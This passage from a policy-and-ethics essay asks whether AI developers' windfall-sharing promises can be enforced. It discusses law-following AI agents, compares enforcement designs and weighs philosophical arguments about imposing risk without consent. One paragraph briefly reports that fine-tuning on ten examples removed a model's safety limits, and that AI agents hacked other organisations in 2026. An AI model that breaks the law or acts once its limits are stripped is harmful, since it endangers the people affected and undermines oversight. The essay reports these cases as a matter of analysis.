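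*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The law already requires this of human employees, who can't excuse a crime by saying their employer ordered it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents will refuse illegal actions before giving them official power.

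Law-following agents would refuse to falsify a company's accounts or bribe a witness, but they would help with much of what a company might do to escape a windfall debt, because searching for loopholes, lobbying and prolonging a lawsuit are all legal. Breaking the contract is normally not a crime either, so an agent might reasonably conclude that the company was free to stop paying and face a claim for damages. That would change once a judge ordered the company to pay, because disobeying a court order is contempt of court. The design would therefore help most with collection. A company that ran on these agents would struggle to hide its money from a court, and could not use them to resist by force the officers who came to collect it.

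The company that trains the agents could also remove their limits. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid many of the safety limits on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Later models may be harder to alter, but their developer has the models themselves and could keep a second version without the limits. As with Cotra's similar idea, an independent party would have to test the versions the company actually used. Agents may also break the law without anyone altering them. According to the Business Times article, a human employee who had hacked other organisations, as AI agents did in 2026, would face criminal charges.

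Changing the law that the agents follow would also change their behaviour. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey it, and so to shape the rules that govern them. If a company persuaded Congress to cancel its windfall debt, its law-following agents would correctly help it stop paying. Research on law-following AI is at an early stage, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only "plausibly desirable".

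### What each design still needs

The table rates each design against the failures covered earlier. The ratings are rough judgements. "Own rule" means the company has enough force to ignore the state.

| Design | Outspending | Relocation | Influence | Dependence | Own rule | What someone must still do after the company is powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen courts | no | partly | partly | no | no | sue, win and collect |
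| Shared AI for litigation | partly | no | no | no | no | make the company share it, then sue, win and collect |
| Tradable claim | yes | no | partly | no | no | sue, win and collect |
| Mortgages in several countries | partly | partly | partly | partly | no | seize property in each country |
| Shares given to a trust early | yes | partly | partly | partly | no | defend the trust's ownership |
| Public stake | yes | partly | no | no, may worsen it | no | use the votes against the public's own income |
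| Law-following AI | no | no | partly | no | partly | check that nobody has altered the AI |

If each of the six steps of enforcement, from duty to collection, had an independent 80% chance of succeeding, all six would succeed about 26% of the time. Courts, shared AI and a tradable claim improve the odds at some steps, but all six must still succeed. A trust that already owns its shares doesn't have to complete any of them to keep its stake. If the company challenged the trust's ownership, the company would have to find a forum and win there.

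Acting early helps only if control also leaves the company. Developers can train AI to follow the law before they become powerful, but the AI still needs constant checking because the developer can retrain it. A public stake moves control to a government, which could then trade it away, much as officials let OpenAI replace its capped-profit promise. An early transfer of shares to a trust depends least on later enforcement, but a company that had escaped state control altogether could also ignore the trust's ownership. The transfer also costs a company far more at the outset than a promise does, and the cost grows with the company's value.

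## Whether only outside enforcement can justify exposing people to risk

AI developers offer shared gains from AI as a reason for putting other people in danger, so those people can fairly ask how sure the gains are. If sharing the gains were simply a gift, nobody could complain when a company chose a cheaper and less reliable way to promise it than handing over shares early.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) openly gives that reason, stating that the benefits of AGI outweigh the risks, provided developers take appropriate precautions. Many experts think the risks are high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if companies and governments carry on as they are. The panel counted either more than a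 million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so many of the outcomes they had in mind might kill few people.

### The argument and who defends it

The case for outside enforcement has five premises:

1. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on people without their consent must be able to justify it to each of them.
2. AI developers impose such a risk, and they offer future benefits as the justification.
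3. A future benefit counts towards the justification only if the people exposed have assurance of receiving it.
4. A promisor that can break its word at will gives no assurance.
5. A successful developer will be able to break its word at will, unless someone beyond its reach can enforce the promise.

If all five are true, a developer can't justify the risk by pointing to future benefits unless someone beyond its reach can make it deliver them.

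No philosopher appears to have defended the whole argument. Its parts come from people working on different problems, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

The idea that a risk must be justified to each person fits best with T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. A large gain for most people doesn't automatically justify an act, because each person's objection needs its own answer.

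Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, connect the risk with the benefits. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds machines far more intelligent than people, she bears her share of the danger, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the gains if things go well. But they address this to anyone who already cares about fairness, and they ask only for a "reasonable degree" of compensation. They don't say that a court must be able to enforce it. (Bostrom had observed in 2014 that a windfall clause is worth something only as far as people can trust it.)

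The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits" supports requiring assurance. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes the remark and applies it to developers, who should give reasons to believe that particular people will actually benefit.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to be suspicious of promisors who can do as they like. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he says a person suffers domination when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for talking about politics but chooses not to. The worker speaks freely only because the employer allows it. In the ancient Roman version, a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he wants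 all his life is still a slave.

O'Keefe and colleagues raised the objection to their own Windfall Clause that a successful developer could escape its promises. This is a prediction, and saying that the developer will escape is too strong, since the US government could still halt sales of Anthropic's newest models in 2026. It is easier to defend the claim that the developer may escape, but then the argument shows only that the promised benefits are uncertain.

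The premise that developers justify the risk by offering future benefits also has a problem. The Google DeepMind paper lists higher living standards, deeper knowledge and easier innovation. Much of this would reach people through products and discoveries that nobody had promised them. A company that invents a cure, for example, has a commercial reason to sell it. Such benefits don't depend on a court, but they do depend on the company wanting customers. A company that kept its best systems for itself would have less reason to spread the gains, and the girl in Azerbaijan might not be able to afford the cure.

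### Whether everyone needs an answer

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would reject the argument because they think a developer may expose the girl to danger without offering her anything if other people gain enough. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece by a critic of this view, claims that a large fraction of people in AI development hold it or lean towards it. If so, some of the people imposing the risk don't think they owe each person a justification, though they would still need to show that the total gain is likely.

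A more practical objection is that a duty to satisfy everybody would stop all progress, because someone will always disagree. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers a version of this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). A patient can refuse an operation, but if each of eight billion people could veto a technology, no large project would ever go ahead. He concludes that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't carry over to such projects.

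The premise survives this because it requires a justification, which a person can refuse unreasonably. People already impose small risks on one another when they drive. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that everyone would accept such a system, because each person may impose ordinary risks in exchange for bearing them. Nozick noticed that this is unfair to children who die before they can impose such risks themselves. The girl in Azerbaijan is in the same position with AI, since she will never train a model that endangers anyone in California.

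It is harder to settle how much it matters that a risk is small. In 1998 Scanlon thought that a person's objection to a principle shouldn't weaken because the harm was unlikely to happen to them, but he later decided this was a mistake. The argument about enforcement depends on his later view. If the objection of someone who dies counted in full, however unlikely the death, paying the survivors could hardly ever answer it, whether or not a court could enforce the payment.

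### What a promise that might fail is worth

The demand for assurance looks too strict, because people often reasonably accept uncertain benefits. A promise with a 70% chance of being kept should presumably count for about 70% of what it would be worth if it were certain to be kept.

Suppose AI will kill a person with probability *r*. If it doesn't, the person is due a benefit worth *B*, and the company has a probability *k* of paying. If *L* is the money value of avoiding death, the benefit outweighs the risk when

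$$k(1-r)B \ge rL, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r \le \frac{kB}{kB+L}$$

American regulators put *L* at about $13 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. For *B*, Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so rich that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, or $1 million over 25 years, ignoring interest. The $247 billion a year in the running example would give everyone only about $31 a year, or $775 over the same period.

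| Chance that the company pays | Largest risk of death that $40,000 a year outweighs | Largest risk that $31 a year outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 14 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 131 | 1 in 170,000 |

These figures are crude. Nobody knows how much a person would want in return for accepting a one-in-fourteen chance of dying, and the amount is probably far more than a formula based on small risks suggests. Someone living on $2,000 a year would also value $40,000 much more than a rich American would.

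The table still shows the difference between a weakened justification and one that fails. If the risk is 1%, the promise of $40,000 a year is enough when it is certain to be kept. It is also enough, though less strongly, when it is 70% likely to be kept, but not when it is 10% likely. If the risk is 6%, the certain promise is enough and the 70% promise isn't. So the premise that an unassured benefit counts for nothing is false, but weak assurance can make a justification fail when the risk is close to the limit.

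The size of the benefit matters even more than enforcement. A perfectly enforced Windfall Clause paying $31 a year would outweigh only a tiny risk.

A single promise also has to cover every risk the company takes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of human extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, the total risk of extinction would exceed 7% after four releases and 50% after 35.

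The objection also assumes that a company is equally likely to pay whether it owes a little or a lot. Earlier sections give reasons to think it would be least likely to pay when it owed the most. Suppose that there is an 80% chance of a modest success, in which each person is due $100, and a 20% chance of an enormous one, in which each is due $10,000. The company would pay with a probability of 85% after the modest success but only 10% after the enormous one. Its overall chance of paying is

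$$0.8\times0.85+0.2\times0.1=0.70$$

This promise is worth an average of $268 to each person, 13% of the $2,080 it would be worth if the company always kept it. A promise with a 70% chance of payment can therefore be worth far less than 70% as much as a certain one, and outside enforcement would add most of its value in the cases where it is hardest to arrange.

Pettit argues instead that when an agent has power over someone, that power is a concern in addition to the chance that the agent will use it, and remains one however small the chance. A company with a 30% chance of not paying differs from weather with a 30% chance of spoiling a harvest, because the company decides whether to pay. If it could raise the chance of payment to 95% by signing a contract and accepting a court's authority, the people at risk have good reason to reject an offer without those commitments.

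This reply shows that a company owes the best assurance it can reasonably give. Sometimes that would be a contract, and sometimes a public pledge may be the best available.

Pettit's theory also applies more clearly to the danger than to the payment. He is concerned with interference in people's basic liberties, and a company that withholds money it promised a stranger doesn't obviously interfere with her choices. A company that can decide alone to put her life at risk more clearly has power over her. It would keep that power even if a court made it pay in full, much as a master would keep his power over a slave to whom he owed a legally enforceable allowance.

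### Trusting a company's character

People also get assurance from friends, whom they never expect to sue. Scanlon (1998) explains how in *Promising*. He contrasts philosophers who trace the duty to keep a promise to a useful social practice with those who, like him, think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person who relied on it. His rule, which doesn't refer to courts, is that someone who knowingly gives another person a wanted assurance that they will do something must normally do it or be released.

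In one of Scanlon's examples, a man asks someone who has learned an embarrassing secret about him to promise never to tell it. The promise won't change anything he does, but he still has a reason to want it. The girl in Azerbaijan couldn't change her plans either if a company promised her a share of its windfall, and by Scanlon's reasoning she could still have a reason to want the assurance. What assurance adds to a confident expectation is less clear. The course notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) retell the example, and their author admits to not fully understanding the difference.

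If promises bind because they give assurance, a promisor nobody trusts may not be bound. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) defends Scanlon against the charge of circular reasoning, but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises at all. Applied to companies, the theory might mean that one with a terrible reputation had no duty to keep its word because nobody had believed it, which can't be right. Other theories avoid this problem, including the "normative power" theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which people can create an obligation simply by promising.

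The argument for enforcement doesn't depend on which of these theories is correct. A company may have a moral duty to keep a promise even if the people at risk have no good reason to rely on it. They can blame the company if it breaks the promise, but such a promise doesn't help justify exposing them to the danger beforehand.

So a promisor who is free to cheat can sometimes give assurance, if the other side knows its character well. But character is a weak basis for a company promise meant to last decades. The chief executive who made it will probably have left by then, and so may many of the employees who believed in it. If each new chief executive had a 90% chance of honouring the promise, and a single refusal ended it for good, it would have about a 59% chance of surviving five changes of chief executive. The records of OpenAI and Anthropic give some support for this caution, since both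 companies gave up important early commitments within seven years, though each offered reasons.

Reputation is different because it depends on what other people can do. Pettit accepts that law isn't always necessary. He thinks social norms, or the fear of losing others' respect, may sometimes be "manifestly enough" to stop the rich and powerful from misusing their power. "Manifestly" matters because the people at risk must be able to see that the pressure works. Customers and lenders who could hurt a company for breaking its word are beyond its control, so they can provide outside enforcement without a court. But they can do this only while the company needs them, so reputation is weakest in the case the argument is about.

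### Whether the demand forbids too much

Enforcement is never certain either, because a claim can fail at any step from proving a duty to collecting a judgment. Requiring certainty would rule out every risk that people take for a later benefit, including dams, vaccines and pension funds that invest in shares.

Nozick faced a similar problem when he asked how a society could let people drive if they couldn't afford to compensate anyone they injured. Banning them, he thought, would punish many who would never hurt anyone, such as a person with epilepsy who might drive safely for a lifetime. He concluded that the public may sometimes forbid the activity but must then compensate the people it restricts for the disadvantage. He thought nobody had to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them, or a factory owner for stopping him from using a dangerous process near their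 homes. AI development seems closer to the factory case, since a company that can't build the most dangerous systems still has plenty of other ways to earn a living.

Laws on dangerous activities usually require reasonable assurance, not certainty. Most American states require drivers to carry insurance, although insurers sometimes fail. Owners of American nuclear power plants must buy insurance and, after an accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these cover about $16 billion. The law also limits what owners owe beyond that, so victims of a very large accident might not get full compensation. But owners can't start running a plant with only a promise to pay if they feel able to when an accident happens.

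This suggests a more modest test for AI developers, under which a promise counts if it is about as reliable as those the law already demands from people who endanger others. A pledge that the company can withdraw with a blog post would fail this test. A contract with a decent chance of enforcement might pass, especially one with the protections described in the previous section.

Overcharging is also a danger. Bostrom and colleagues warn that making people pay for all the risks they create, while others enjoy most of the benefits, could be worse than not charging them at all. Suppose a new AI system brings the world gains of $100 billion, of which its developer keeps $10 billion, and creates risks worth $20 billion. A developer that had to pay for all the risk would stand to lose $10 billion and would cancel the project, and the world would miss a net gain of $80 billion. This is a good reason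 for the public to share the cost of compensation, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide how much it will pay, since the developer has an interest in claiming that its system benefits the world enormously.

### Risks that governments impose

Governments have also endangered everyone when no higher power could punish them. In July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test, and nobody outside the project had a say. Some physicists had worried that the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged this very unlikely, but Häggström notes that they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report.

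In 2000, a US government laboratory was preparing to start a particle collider, and a few people feared that it could create a strange form of matter that would consume the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. Some also argued that astronomical evidence alone was reassuring because it put the risk below one in 50 million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent replied that with six billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean an average of 120 deaths. He thought this was unacceptable even after counting the experiment's benefits.

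If a promise can justify a grave risk only when a higher power can enforce it, these governments were in the same position as a company beyond the law. So anyone who thinks some of the risks governments impose are acceptable seems to have to reject the argument.

Pettit answers that a government can be under control even with nobody above it, because its citizens can control it together. The rules must let people leave, make the laws apply to everyone alike, and give voters, courts and protesters ways to challenge officials. He suggests testing the result by considering someone who loses out from a decision, such as a person who finds a new prison next door. That person should have good reason to see the decision as bad luck under a fair system rather than the work of hostile officials.

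The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that citizens strong enough to control a government could also gang up on any one person, so everyone would still live under someone's power. Pettit replies that citizens can act together only in ways for which they already have a shared plan, such as an election. Drivers, for example, avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a way to decide together to attack cyclists.

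On this view, ordinary public risks can meet the standard, but the Trinity test didn't, because a secret wartime project gave citizens no way to challenge it. That seems reasonable, though some will disagree. But Pettit's controls work for citizens, and the girl in Azerbaijan can't vote in an American election or easily sue in an American court. If a US court can enforce a company's promise to her and the US government can cancel it, the promise is out of the company's control but still depends on the goodwill of people who don't answer to her. She would need enforcement that no single government controlled, which is much harder to arrange.

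### Payment, death and consent

Even perfect enforcement might not be enough to justify exposing people to risk. Nozick imagined someone telling a stranger that he might break the stranger's arm next month, and would pay $2,000 if he did. The money might fully make up for a broken arm, and someone who broke an arm slipping on a neighbour's path might feel lucky to get it. But most people threatened this way would spend the month frightened. Nozick thought this was a reason to ban some acts even when victims are fully compensated, because people who are frightened but never hurt get nothing for their fear.

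He described three ways to treat a risky act. A society can ban it, allow it if the person responsible pays those who are hurt, or allow it only if that person pays everyone who faces the risk. Paying only the victims doesn't work when the harm is death, so he thought the next best choice might be to pay everyone at risk. Bostrom and colleagues' Risk Compensation Principle similarly recommends compensating people for the risk itself, especially when the victim's death would make full payment afterward impossible.

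A windfall promise pays the survivors if AI goes well, but gives nothing to people who die. Nozick suggested that people could sell an investor the right to a payment due after their death, and enjoy the money while they were alive. That might help with a disaster that killed thousands, but not with human extinction, since no investor would survive to collect.

Paying everyone in advance would avoid this problem, but the cost depends almost entirely on the size of the risk. At the American figure of $13 million a life, each person would receive $130,000 for a 1% risk of death. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1,040 trillion, nearly nine times the world's yearly output. Even at $1 million a life, it would be $80 trillion.

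Paying people is also different from asking their permission. Häggström compares AI developers with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developers, the driver asks the passengers first. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in a 2026 column in Daily Maverick, makes the same complaint: "Did they ask eight billion people?"

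Nozick would allow some acts without the victim's consent if getting it is impossible or very expensive and the act's benefits are large enough to cover compensation for the harm. Asking each of eight billion people for consent would certainly be expensive. But he excludes acts that make people afraid, and notes that the person responsible may be unable to afford the compensation. Both exceptions could apply to dangerous AI.

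Häggström's alternative is collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that nothing like this existed. The 2026 congressional elections came closer, since AI was a real campaign issue, but voters were choosing members of Congress, not deciding whether companies may take a particular risk. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in the Indian Express in 2026, ask why the firms that gain most from moving first should also judge when a system is too dangerous.

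Consent would weaken the claim that only enforcement can justify the risk. People who understood the danger could reasonably vote to accept it based on a promise that no court would enforce, or with no promise at all. A developer might also have a justification unrelated to sharing money. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. If he is right, everyone who survives benefits, even if no one can enforce a promise to share money. But he could be wrong, and a developer racing its rivals has a strong incentive to agree with him.

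Outside enforcement alone therefore cannot justify exposing people to risk, and it is not always necessary. It matters most when a developer's justification depends on money or access it has promised to people who never agreed to the danger.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) holds that benefits could justify a risk of extinction only if the chance were negligible, for example below 0.001% a century. Lowering the risk also makes compensation affordable. At one chance in a million, the same $13 million figure gives $13 a person, and a company could pay everyone on Earth in advance for about $104 billion.
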